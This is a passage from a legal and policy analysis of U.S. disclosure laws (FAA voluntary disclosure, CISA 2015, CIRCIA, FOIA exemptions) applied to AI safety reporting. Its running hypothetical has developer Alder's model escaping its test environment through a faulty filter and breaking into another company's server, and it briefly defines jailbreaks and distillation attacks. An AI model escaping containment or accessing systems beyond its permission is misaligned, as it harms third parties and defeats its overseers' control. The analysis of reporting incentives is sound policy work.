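The prospect of a waiver may have helped prompt Southwest to tell the FAA about the problem a day after discovering it. The FAA's written criteria were also strict enough that the principal inspector would have rejected the disclosure if he had applied them. Southwest had not stopped the violation, and its fix did not address why it kept missing inspections.

But nobody checked the principal inspector's decision. He encouraged the disclosure, accepted it and closed it, and the program did not require his manager to review it. His contact at Southwest was a former FAA inspector who had once reported to him and had joined the airline two weeks after leaving the agency. The principal inspector later admitted that he should have grounded the aircraft but had wanted to avoid a negative effect on the FAA.

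His explanation shows the danger of having one office both receive disclosures and enforce the rules. That office had not reviewed Southwest's system for following safety directives since 1999, and 21 key inspections were at least five years overdue. Punishing the airline might have drawn attention to the office's neglect. Combining the two roles had also caused trouble in 1975, when pilots avoided the FAA's reporting program because they feared the agency, but at Southwest it failed because the inspector and the airline were too close.

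Sending the disclosure to NASA would not have solved this, because NASA would have removed the airline's name under ASRS's rules and has no power to ground aircraft. A report of a continuing danger has to reach someone who can stop it, so the inspector general recommended more checks within the FAA, including a second reviewer for each disclosure and an independent office to investigate employees' safety concerns.

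### Reforms and later audits

In May 2008 the FAA began requiring one of its office managers to approve each disclosure and a senior airline official to sign it. It also started work on a rule that would bar former inspectors for two years from representing airlines they had inspected. It resisted the inspector general's proposal to rotate supervisory inspectors, estimating that moving every flight inspector every three years would cost $129.3 million a year, or $12 million for principal inspectors alone.

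Congress turned some of these changes into law in 2012. Inspectors now have to verify that airlines are correcting the underlying causes of a violation and check whether the same causes have led to one before. A supervisor also has to approve each disclosure. By 2014 a dedicated FAA office was investigating safety concerns from the agency's own employees, according to the FAA's *2014 Annual Report*.

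In 2014 the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* found that the FAA had improved at ensuring disclosures met the requirements but still did not know what had caused the violations, partly because it did not require airlines to identify the causes. The current circular now requires airlines that file online to identify root causes. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015) also found that a similar program for hazardous materials lacked an adequate framework for checking that airlines' fixes worked. The 2014 audit examined the quality of the FAA's reviews and its use of the data, so it does not show how many violations airlines would have hidden without the waiver.

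### Alder under the airline rules

Suppose a regulator that could fine AI developers copied the airline program and required developers to keep unreleased models inside their test environments. Alder stopped the test as soon as its engineers noticed the escape, so it would probably meet the program's condition that a company promptly stop the violation. But it would have only 24 hours to report, and would probably miss the deadline if it waited for its lawyers' memorandum. Brook might also discover the intrusion and tell the regulator first.

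The engineer's email would cause more trouble. The FAA defines reckless conduct as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. If her manager read the warning and continued the test, Alder could fail that condition. If he never opened the email, Alder could argue that it had been careless but not reckless. Alder would still have to explain, as part of its fix, why no one acted on the warning, because repairing the filter alone would repeat Southwest's mistake.

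Even a prompt report might not qualify, since the FAA ordinarily refuses disclosures connected with an accident or incident. Alder would learn the regulator's decision only after reporting, and the regulator could then use the whole report against it, so a cautious company might stay silent. Alder would have had a much better chance of a waiver three weeks earlier, when the filter was faulty but no one had been harmed. If the engineer had been able to use an employee program like the airlines', her warning could have reached the regulator then, and Alder could still have applied for its own waiver.

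A rule copied from Part 193 would not guarantee Brook a warning either. Part 193 lets the FAA release a disclosure to correct a continuing danger, but Alder has already stopped the test and could soon repair the filter.

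## Limits on use and on lawsuits: the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

An airline that discloses a missed inspection hopes to avoid a fine, but a company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim. It has more reason to fear lawsuits from customers whose data appears in the report, antitrust trouble if it warns competitors, and regulators who use the report against it. Congress addressed those fears in December 2015 with CISA 2015, now sections 1501 to 1510 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. The Act contains no penalty waiver. Sharing is voluntary, and officials may not require it or make a contract or the government's own warnings conditional on it.

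### What a company may share

The protections cover a "cyber threat indicator", which is information necessary to describe or identify an attack or a weakness that an attacker could use. It might be a software flaw, a method of getting past a security control, a trick that leads employees to let an intruder in, or the address of a server from which attackers control infected machines. It can also be the actual or potential harm from an attack, including a description of the stolen data. Any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat also counts, unless another law forbids disclosing it. Companies can also share "defensive measures", such as a filter rule that blocks the attack.

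Congress defined a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. It excluded actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only break a consumer's terms of service. A security vulnerability is a feature of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a control protecting a system or its information. The current U.S. Code takes these definitions from section 650 of the same title. They are all limited to attacks on computers and data, and that limit is important for AI.

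The gap in Alder's network filter is a vulnerability. Alder's engineers could describe the gap, how the model got through it and which server the model reached. The engineer's email is harder to include. Alder could argue that ignoring warnings is a flaw in its procedures, but a message showing who knew what, and when, is hardly necessary to describe that flaw. A company can therefore file a complete indicator without explaining why nobody had fixed the problem, which is what Southwest's inspectors most needed to understand.

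### Removing personal data

Before sharing an indicator, a company has to remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat and that it knows at the time to be about a specific person. Its staff can review each indicator, or it can use software that strips out such data. A bank reporting a fraudulent email, for example, can include the malicious link but has to remove the customer's account number.

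The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) reports that privacy was one of the main concerns when Congress debated the bill, and that recent inspector general reviews have not found personal information shared in violation of the Act. That record comes mostly from technical data such as web addresses, which contain little about individuals. Alder's logs may show everything the model read on Brook's server, including customers' messages. Removing irrelevant personal data could take days, and if Alder knowingly left any in, it could lose the liability shield, which covers only sharing that follows the Act's rules.

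### Suits that the shield bars

Section 1505 bars two kinds of lawsuit against private companies and requires courts to dismiss them promptly. The first is over monitoring traffic on a company's own network, or on the network of a customer who has consented in writing, which might otherwise lead to claims under wiretapping or privacy law. The second is over sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure. Section 1505 does not mention protective actions, although the Congressional Research Service lists them among the shielded activities. Congress authorized companies to operate defensive measures but did not bar suits over the results.

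A company is protected from lawsuits over sharing only if it shares for a cybersecurity purpose and removes personal data as the Act requires. If it shares with the federal government, it must also use a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) process that accepts indicators by email, web form or automated connection. Congress made two exceptions to the requirement to use the DHS process. A company can talk to another agency about an indicator it has already shared, and a regulated company can talk to its own regulator about a threat.

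If Alder emailed its report directly to CAISI, the email would probably not qualify for either exception, because it would not follow up an earlier report and CAISI is not Alder's regulator. The Act would still authorize the disclosure, and the report would still be exempt from FOIA, but Alder would lose its protection from private lawsuits. Alder could keep that protection by filing with DHS, which distributes indicators to a fixed list of departments. The list includes CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, but also the Justice Department, so Alder's account would reach the prosecutors it worries about.

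The Act's limits on use and on lawsuits do not cover the breach itself. Suppose attackers use an unpatched flaw to steal a hospital's patient records, and the hospital reports the flaw to DHS. A patient cannot sue the hospital for making the report, but she can still sue it for leaving the flaw unpatched or for waiting months to tell her about the theft.

The Act also creates no duty to share indicators, and no duty for those who receive them to warn others or act on them. If Alder reported the escape and DHS did nothing, Brook would have no claim under the Act against DHS or any company that had seen the report, though another law might require a warning.

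Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) emphasizes that the Act also overrides conflicting state law and that its authorizations apply despite other laws. Without these provisions, a company sharing logs would have to check the privacy and surveillance rules of every state where its customers live. The law firm, which advises companies, says the provisions let organizations share without fear of crippling litigation. Congress left private contracts in place, so Alder would still have to check whether it had promised a customer or supplier to keep the same information confidential.

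### Warning competitors

The antitrust exemption lets private companies exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. Alder could tell its rivals about the filter gap the afternoon its engineers found it, and send them the repair. It would not need to go through DHS, because that condition applies only to sharing with the federal government.

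The exemption does not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. It would probably not protect the rivals if they agreed to postpone their next models until all of them had repaired their filters, because they would be coordinating future products. Engineers could share details of the flaw freely, but they would need a lawyer's advice before discussing release dates.

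### Privilege, trade secrets and public records

A company that gives an indicator to the federal government does not waive any privilege or legal protection, including trade secret protection. If the company designates the indicator as its commercial, financial and proprietary information, the government must treat it that way. The rule against waiver covers only what a company gives to the federal government, so Alder would be wise to keep its lawyers' analysis out of any warning to rivals. It should also leave the memorandum out of its report to DHS, because an assessment of Alder's legal exposure does not describe a threat and the Act would not preserve the memorandum's privilege.

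The Act exempts shared indicators from FOIA and from state and local public-records laws. Congress directed officials to withhold them "without discretion", so if a journalist asked DHS for reports of escaped models, DHS would have to withhold Alder's report.

Once Brook sues over the intrusion, it can also demand relevant documents, including the report, directly from Alder, because the disclosure exemption binds only government bodies. CISA 2015 has no rule that keeps an indicator out of evidence in a private lawsuit, so Brook could read the report to a jury unless a privilege applies.

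### What officials may do with an indicator

The Act lets federal officials use indicators for more than cybersecurity, although Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) describes it as limiting agencies to cybersecurity purposes. Besides countering cybersecurity threats and finding vulnerabilities, officials may use indicators to respond to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and to protect children from serious threats. They may also use them to investigate and prosecute crimes that arise from the threats of death or serious harm, as well as identity theft, computer fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

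The computer-fraud offenses include section 1030 of Title 18, the main federal law against unauthorized access to computers. Congress was presumably thinking of outside hackers, but it did not exempt the company that submits the report. A prosecutor who suspected Alder of breaking into Brook's server could therefore use Alder's own report against it. Alder would have a good defense, since the offense generally requires intent and the escape was an accident.

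Regulators face a tighter limit. No federal, state, tribal or local government may use an indicator that a company has given to the federal government to regulate any company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. The ban also covers regulating anything a company does to comply with mandatory standards. An exception lets agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity use indicators to inform their regulations. If 20 developers reported the same gap, such an agency could write a rule requiring better filters, but it could not fine those developers based on their reports.

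The word "lawful" weakens this protection. An agency could argue that leaving a known gap open was itself unlawful, so the bar did not apply. Alder would answer that punishing past carelessness is not on the list of permitted purposes, and a court would have to decide. The FAA's rule for ASRS gives reporters more protection in one way, because it expressly covers information derived from a report. Congress did not include those words for indicators, so an agency might use Alder's report to find other evidence and build its case on that.

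### Three disclosures by an AI developer

The Act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share intelligence on attacks. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that they would benefit from updating. Whether the definitions cover an AI developer's disclosure depends on what the developer wants to share.

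**A stolen-weights alert.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If hackers steal them, they breach the confidentiality of data on the developer's system, which is the kind of threat Congress meant the act to address. The intruders' addresses, the flaw they used and a description of the stolen file are all indicators. The developer might also want to warn that the stolen model can help people build weapons. It could call that warning a description of the incident's potential harm, which the definition of an indicator includes, but a full set of test results would probably go beyond what is necessary to describe the theft.

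A **jailbreak** is a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. If a jailbreak makes a company's AI assistant hand over other customers' files, it defeats a control that protects data, and the developer can share it as an indicator. If it only makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison, nobody has harmed the computer or its data, because the chatbot's refusals protect the public from the answer. The user may have only violated consumer terms of service, which Congress excluded from the definition of a cybersecurity threat. A developer could still argue that refusals are security controls, but it couldn't be very certain that the Act protects its sharing.

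Daniel's example of a gap is the distillation attack, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one. The attacker may use ordinary paid accounts and ask ordinary questions, without breaking into the developer's computers. The attack harms the developer commercially and possibly harms national security. Whether the Act covers it may depend on whether the attacker also used stolen credentials or got around a technical limit.

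Developers and AI institutes test whether a model gives people with little training meaningful help in making a biological weapon. A worrying result describes what the model knows, not an attack on a computer or a weakness in a security control, so it falls outside the Act's definition of a cyber threat indicator. The developer could still give the result to CAISI, but CISA 2015 would not shield the developer from lawsuits, exempt the result from FOIA, or extend its antitrust exemption to comparing findings with rivals. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only among the reasons for which officials may use an indicator they already hold.

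CISA 2015 therefore protects developers most when they disclose incidents in which they are victims, and least when they disclose dangers they have found in their own products. An AI institute has the most trouble getting the latter kind of disclosure elsewhere.

### The same promises with a duty attached

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires companies in important industries to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS. The Congressional Research Service treats CIRCIA as a complement to CISA 2015, which covers information sharing.

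| | CISA 2015 | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any company that chooses to | Covered companies must, others may |
| What they report | Threat indicators and defensive measures | Substantial incidents and ransom payments |
| Suits over the act of reporting | Barred | Barred |
| The report as evidence in a private suit | No special rule | Barred |
| Use by regulators | Barred against lawful activities | Barred if the information came solely from the report, unless the regulator accepts these reports in place of its own |
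| Release under FOIA | Exempt | Exempt |
| Suits over the breach | Allowed | Allowed |

The bar on evidence is the most useful addition for a company in Alder's position. Nobody can demand or use a CIRCIA report, or the drafts and notes that the company created solely to prepare it, in court or before a regulator. Other records stay available. If Alder had filed such a report, Brook could not show it to a jury, but it could still obtain the engineer's email and the original logs and use them to prove its case. Alder's decision to report would therefore give Brook no extra evidence.

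Congress also encouraged companies to report on time by giving them protections that they can lose if the agency has to subpoena them. If the agency suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask for information and then issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours. The agency may pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it.

These duties do not bind anyone yet because the agency has not finished the rule that puts them into effect. It proposed the rule in April 2024. Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reported that the agency had missed target dates in October 2025 and May 2026 and was aiming for September. The agency missed that date too and sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review on October 1, 2026, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing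 New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gave early 2027 as the expected effective date.

Under the proposal, a company would have 72 hours to report an incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The agency estimated that about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors would have to comply. Information technology is one of those sectors, so a large AI developer would probably have to comply, though most small businesses would not.

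CIRCIA may not yet require anyone to report Alder's escape, because it places the duty on the company that experiences an incident. The clearest victim is Brook, but Brook does not know about the intrusion, so its 72 hours have not started. Alder knows about the intrusion but may have no duty to report it, unless the escape also counts as a substantial incident on its own systems. Congress wrote the law for attackers who will never report themselves. When an AI model breaks into someone else's server, however, the developer is the source of the attack and also the party best able to describe it.

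### Whether the protections increased sharing

The government's main channel for indicators is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange that DHS runs. A company signs written terms, sets up a server that connects to the exchange and links that server to its security equipment. Its machines then receive warnings, such as one about a malicious website, and can block the site without waiting for a person to read an email. Companies can send indicators back the same way or let an industry group submit them.

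The Congressional Research Service reports that this exchange primarily distributes indicators from government agencies, with companies contributing some. This suggests that the liability shield has not drawn out large amounts of private information through the exchange. Companies may be sharing more through industry groups and direct contacts, which the Act also protects but nobody counts centrally.

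Congress required inspectors general at several departments to review the Act's operation every two years. Their auditors answer the same questions for a joint report to Congress. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026), which covers 2023 and 2024, follows earlier reviews in 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024. These reviews can show whether agencies follow the rules, including the privacy rules, but auditors cannot observe which warnings companies would have withheld without the shield.

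Wiley Rein argues that the Act enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. The firm says cooperation between companies and the FBI helped contain the intruders and led officials to share information with 80 other countries. The FBI has praised that cooperation. But phone companies have strong reasons of their own to call the FBI when a foreign government breaks into their networks, so it is unclear from this case how much the legal protections added.

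### What happened when the law lapsed

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it has lapsed twice. Each extension so far has been a provision in a spending bill.

| Date | Event | In force until |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Congress passes the Act | September 30, 2025 |
| October 1, 2025 | First lapse begins, with a government shutdown | |
| November 12, 2025 | The bill that reopens the government extends the Act | January 30, 2026 |
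| January 31, 2026 | Second lapse begins | |
| February 3, 2026 | The president signs an extension retroactive to September 30, 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill extends the Act | December 11, 2026 |

Before the latest extension, the Congressional Research Service warned that if the Act expired, companies might become less willing to share and the market for some cybersecurity services might collapse. The first lapse, which lasted six weeks, roughly tested these fears. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged that it had a limited effect on real-world sharing. A year after the first expiry, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more. Neither Computer Weekly nor Daniel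 gave figures.

Their accounts count against the strongest claims for the shield, but several things may explain why so little changed. Congress was widely expected to renew the law, which was popular, and the Act preserved protection for anything companies had shared before it expired. In February Congress covered the gap retroactively. Daniel's members had already built their sharing arrangements and agreed on terms among themselves, so they needed a statute less than a company deciding whether to share for the first time. If the shield matters mostly at that first decision, a short lapse would do little visible harm, though years of uncertainty would do more.

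The first lapse coincided with the shutdown, which makes the test even harder to interpret. Any drop in exchanges with the government in those weeks could just as easily have come from officials' absence as from the loss of legal protection. Daniel also said that over the following year DHS's cybersecurity agency sent out fewer alerts and NIST began adding context to only some of the vulnerabilities it catalogs. He attributed these changes, which had nothing to do with liability, to reduced staff and funding. Companies that get less information back from the government have less reason to contribute, even when the law protects them.

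The lapses are weak evidence about whether legal protection would lead AI developers to share more. Cybersecurity firms sell protection against the threats they report, and they gain when rivals report too. A developer that discloses a dangerous capability in its own model gets neither benefit, so legal protection might matter more to it, or might be too weak to change its decision.

### The fight over renewal

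A long extension has wide support in both parties. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, to renew the Act through 2035 with some changes, but the full House has not voted on it. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would renew the Act through fiscal 2035. One would also have made the liability protections retroactive to cover the 2025 lapse.

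The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, has blocked a long-term renewal in the Senate. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from trying to restrict speech, and he cites visits by the FBI to Twitter and Facebook. Paul has also objected to the cybersecurity agency's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters accuses him of confusing the 2015 law with the agency that has the same initials. Peters has the stronger argument on the text, because the Act covers technical information about attacks and excludes conduct that the First Amendment protects. Paul's amendment would restrain officials' contacts with social media companies, which don't depend on CISA 2015. But because the law is popular and about to expire, he can use its renewal to press for the amendment.

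Supporters have tried to bypass him through the annual defense bill, which the House passed by 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026, according to Riley, in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035, add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's sharing procedures and address the use of AI for cybersecurity, MeriTalk reported. In July, the Senate failed to begin debate on its own version of the defense bill, by 50 votes to 46, as Democrats cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. On November 1, a coalition of 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep Section 1706 in the final bill.

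Section 1706 would probably help more with AI-assisted hacking than with dangers from AI models themselves. Defining AI would clarify that a company can share, for example, the techniques used in an automated attack. It is less clear that the definition would make a bioweapons test of a model a cyber threat indicator, because that depends on what counts as a threat to an information system. Daniel would prefer to renew the current text for a medium term, which would give Congress time to decide which new kinds of information to add.

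Congress had still not settled the matter in early December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), dated December 3, reported that the defense bill was unfinished and that the White House budget office was preparing for a stopgap spending bill through March 31. Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both chambers in January, so Paul will lose his chairmanship. Peters is retiring, so it is unclear who will lead the committee. Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on it, has co-sponsored his ten-year extension. The Act's protections for new sharing will last only until December 11 unless Congress extends them again.

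### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the Trump administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury Department in which companies and agencies work together to find and repair software flaws. Officials wanted it because AI models can now discover flaws faster than companies can fix them. The clearinghouse carries out part of Executive Order 14409, which required Treasury to set it up in consultation with DHS, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives reports, and participants use a second system to check, rank and disclose the flaws.

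Gold Eagle's legal protections come from CISA 2015. In July, industry groups lobbying for an extension wrote that the administration had made clear that the clearinghouse depends on the Act and would be "fundamentally at risk" without it, Federal News Network reported. If the Act lapsed, participants would keep their protection for flaws they had already submitted, but they would have to decide whether to submit new ones without that protection.

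Even with the Act in force, banks do not know exactly what protection they would get for sharing through Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* advises them to get written answers on whether the liability shield would apply and whether regulators could use the data in investigations. The doubt about the shield probably comes from the channel rule. Treasury is on the list of departments that receive indicators from DHS, but a company that submits a flaw to Gold Eagle has not clearly used the DHS process. The president could remove the doubt by certifying to Congress that a second, similar process is needed and then designating Treasury to run it.

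American Banker also raises a risk that no protection for sharing would remove. Banks must notify their regulators, and sometimes their customers, of serious security problems. If a bank learns through Gold Eagle that attackers are already exploiting a flaw in its systems, those notices may be due earlier than it expected, so a cautious bank might prefer not to receive the warning.

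## Keeping disclosures secret: freedom-of-information exemptions and trade secrets

CISA 2015 requires officials to withhold cyber threat indicators from the public, but much of what an AI developer could tell an institute, such as a worrying test result, is not an indicator. Whether that information stays secret depends on general public records law, which in the United States is FOIA. FOIA has nine exemptions from the duty to release records, and companies rely mainly on two. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires agencies to withhold.

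### Secrecy and immunity

A disclosure exemption governs only what an agency gives the public. An institute that withheld Alder's report from journalists could still pass it to a prosecutor unless another rule prohibited it. Similarly, the FAA may use an airline's rejected disclosure against it. An exemption also doesn't limit what Brook could demand from Alder in a lawsuit, where a judge can order a company to produce even a trade secret, usually with limits on who may see it.

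Congress has also allowed reports to be published but kept them out of court. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings on airline crashes, but section 1154 of Title 49 of the US Code bars anyone from using the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. Passengers' families can read the Board's explanation of a crash, but if they sue, they have to prove the cause with other evidence.

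### What counts as confidential under Exemption 4

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets. It also covers privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person, a term that includes companies.

In freedom-of-information cases, courts read "trade secret" narrowly. According to the *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, limited the term in 1983 to secrets directly related to making a product. It later held that an airbag's features and performance are not trade secrets because they describe the finished product. Most disputes are therefore about whether commercial information is "confidential", a word Congress did not define.

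*National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974) was the leading case for decades. The D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. An agency that wanted to keep a record secret had to show one of these harms.

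In 1992 the same court relaxed the test for information that companies provide voluntarily. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators of American nuclear plants set up the Institute for Nuclear Power Operations, which wrote safety reports and gave them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the Commission would not release them without the Institute's consent, according to Casebriefs' *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nr*. The reports drew on candid comments from plant employees, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. When the Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, asked for the reports, the court ruled that Exemption 4 protects any commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and does not customarily release. The *National Parks* test still applied to information that companies had to provide.

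The distinction suited the government's need for information, because only a company that reports by choice can stop if its reports become public.

The Supreme Court abandoned the harm test in 2019. Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food-stamp payments each year. A trial judge ordered the department to release the figures after finding that this could cause the stores some competitive harm, but not substantial harm. Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the majority in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that "confidential" means private or secret. Commercial information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Three justices would have required proof of some harm.

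The majority left open whether information can be confidential without a government promise. Since then, the federal trial court in Washington has treated a promise as one factor among several, and it accepts implied promises. The Justice Department reports that several courts have held that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if the agency said beforehand that it would publish the information. An AI institute that wants to publish certain findings could therefore tell developers so before they submit anything, though some might then decline to submit.

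In 2016 Congress added its own harm test. An agency can now use most exemptions only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The rule did not apply to Argus Leader's request, which predated it. The trial court in Washington and the federal appeals court in New York now ask whether release would harm the company's commercial or financial interests. The Washington court also considers whether release would discourage others from submitting similar information. A California court has held instead that loss of privacy is enough harm, which makes the rule nearly meaningless for Exemption 4.

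An agency must also back its claim with evidence about the particular company. In March 2026 a judge declined to let the National Cancer Institute withhold records about a medical journal because the official who testified had not explained how they knew the journal's privacy practices, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). A developer that wants protection would be wise to mark its documents, restrict access to them inside the company and have a lawyer ready to testify to both measures.

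### When another statute orders secrecy

Exemption 3 covers information that another federal law tells agencies to withhold. That law must leave officials no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or name the types of information to be withheld. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. The Justice Department's table of these statutes includes one that protects the names of employees who complain to an inspector general. The secrecy rules for airlines' voluntary disclosures and for threat indicators also fall under this exemption.

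Companies have good reasons to prefer Exemption 3 to Exemption 4. Under Exemption 4, a company depends on an official to gather the right evidence, perhaps years later, and persuade a judge that each passage is commercial and confidential. Under Exemption 3, the agency needs to show only that a withholding statute exists and covers the record. The record does not have to be commercial, so the exemption can protect an embarrassing admission as well as a design. Congress also excluded Exemption 3 from the foreseeable-harm rule.

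FOIA normally requires an agency to remove the exempt parts of a record and release the rest. One Washington judge held in April 2026 that this duty does not apply to records properly withheld under Exemption 3, FOIA Advisor reports. The American Society of Access Professionals (2026) describes a case in which the federal firearms bureau had released material by mistake. The court noted that Exemption 3 covered most of the material, which made it "subject to [an] independent legal prohibition on disclosure". A company might therefore keep some protection even after an agency releases its information by mistake.

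Congress must first pass such a statute, and a broad one removes a check on the agency. If Congress exempted everything that developers submit to an institute, a judge could no longer consider whether a particular record deserved secrecy or whether releasing it would harm anyone.

### Penalties for officials and notice to the company

FOIA exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. For much business information, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) does require withholding. It makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or certain financial data without legal authority. A convicted employee faces up to one year in prison and must be removed from the job.

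The Trade Secrets Act covers more than the narrow category of trade secrets in Exemption 4. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit held that it covered at least everything in the exemption, so an agency generally could not release anything that Exemption 4 allowed it to withhold. Since the *Argus Leader* decision widened the exemption, the Act may no longer cover everything the exemption does, and the Ninth Circuit has declined to settle the question. If a record falls outside Exemption 4, FOIA authorizes its release, and an official who releases it commits no crime.

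An official at an AI institute can warn the public about a model without risking prosecution if a statute or valid regulation authorizes the warning, or if the developer agrees to it. Otherwise, a cautious official will probably keep quiet, because disclosing too much risks prosecution, while withholding too much usually leads only to a lawsuit against the agency.

Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, also generally requires an agency that may have to release confidential commercial information to notify the company that supplied it and allow time for objections. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, it must explain why in writing and give the release date. The company can then ask a court to block the release, in a case known as a reverse-FOIA suit.

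Notifying companies can decide whether their information stays secret. In the food-stamp case, the Department of Agriculture lost at trial and chose not to appeal, but it alerted the retailers. Their trade association joined the case, appealed and won in the Supreme Court.

The order does not help the people whose safety the information concerns. If a journalist requested Alder's report, CAISI would notify Alder but not Brook.

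### When disclosure is a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto argued that its research data were such property. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data to register their products. Monsanto objected to provisions that let the agency disclose some of the data and consider them when judging competitors' applications.

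The Supreme Court agreed that such data are property under the Fifth Amendment to the extent that state law protects them as trade secrets. Whether the EPA had taken that property depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- **Before October 22, 1972,** the law gave no guarantee of secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking. O'Connor dissented on this point and thought that public disclosure of the older data would be one.
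- **From then until the end of September 1978,** companies could designate data as trade secrets, and the law exempted those data from disclosure. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- **After the 1978 amendments,** Monsanto knew that the agency might use or disclose the data and submitted them anyway, so there was no taking.

Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the disclosure in advance.

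The timing of a promise therefore matters for AI institutes. Suppose the government promises Alder that its safety tests will stay secret, and Congress later votes to publish all such tests. Alder could demand payment for any trade secrets it had already handed over. It would have no such claim if the government had announced from the start that it might publish serious dangers. A government that offers broad secrecy to get a reporting system started can change the terms for new files, but it may find it costly to withdraw secrecy from old ones.

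### What would happen to Alder's file

Suppose Alder gives CAISI an incident report with logs, the engineer's email, the lawyers' memorandum and the results of its tests of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI then runs similar tests itself. A journalist requests everything. The table shows the likely outcome, assuming no special AI statute applies.

| Record | Exemption 4 | Exemption 3 |
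|---|---|---|
| Incident report and logs | Probably covers the design of the test environment, but perhaps not the fact of the escape | Covers the description of the gap if it is a threat indicator under CISA 2015 |
| Engineer's email | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Lawyers' memorandum | Probably, because it is privileged | No |
| Alder's own test results | Probably, if Alder keeps such results private | No |
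| CAISI's test results | Doubtful | No |

Whether Exemption 4 protects the incident report depends largely on whether its contents are "commercial". In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that information must be commercial in itself, so harm to a company's business from its release is not enough. An Illinois judge ruled in 1998 that passengers' medical emergencies did not become commercial information merely because they happened on commercial flights. Alder could protect the layout of its network, which is part of how it develops its products, but would struggle to show that the escape itself is commercial information. CAISI would probably have to release a redacted report, and a few sentences might be enough for Brook to recognize its own server. Exemption 4 would protect Brook's customer records in the logs, because it covers commercial information about third parties.

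To keep the email secret, Alder would have to argue that a warning about a faulty filter reveals how it runs its business. Courts have split on similar material. In 2018 a Washington judge treated a description of a corporation's compliance program as commercial, but in 2021 a New York judge refused to do so for Volkswagen's program because the agency had not shown that it was intertwined with commercial data. Courts have also refused to count embarrassment as commercial harm.

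Alder could not rely on privilege for the email, because it involved no lawyer. In a 2017 case, a court protected a company's email that expressly asked for legal advice, but not a second email that merely copied in a lawyer. Alder has a much stronger claim to privilege for the memorandum. In 1996, a Missouri court held that a company had kept its privilege after giving its lawyers' analyses to an agency. That case concerned what the agency could release, so Brook could still argue in its own lawsuit that Alder had waived the privilege.

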